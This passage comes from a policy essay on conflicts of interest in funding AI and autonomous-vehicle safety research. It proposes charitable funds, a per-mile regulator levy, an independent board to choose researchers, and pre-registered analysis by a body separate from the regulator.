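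Anthropic's fellowship programme supported their study and the one by Srinivasan and colleagues, and Anthropic employees co-wrote both. The results do not make Anthropic's models look good, so there is no obvious sign of bias. But a company that pays for research can influence which questions researchers ask and which models they study. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, because Anthropic's software for running agents was the easiest to use.

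Public or charitable money would widen the choice. The Lloyd's Register Foundation, a charity, paid for the York programme. Topcu and colleagues wanted their network of institutes to be an objective source of information for the public and policymakers. A regulator could also charge a small levy. At one cent a mile, Waymo would pay about $2 million a year, enough for the three cheapest studies in the table. The money should go into a common fund, and an independent board should choose the researchers, so that no company picks the people who study it.

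The regulator has a stake in the results too, because an official who introduced a rule would prefer to hear that it works. A separate body should therefore analyse the data. Before seeing any data, it should publish its method and state what result would lead the regulator to change the rule.
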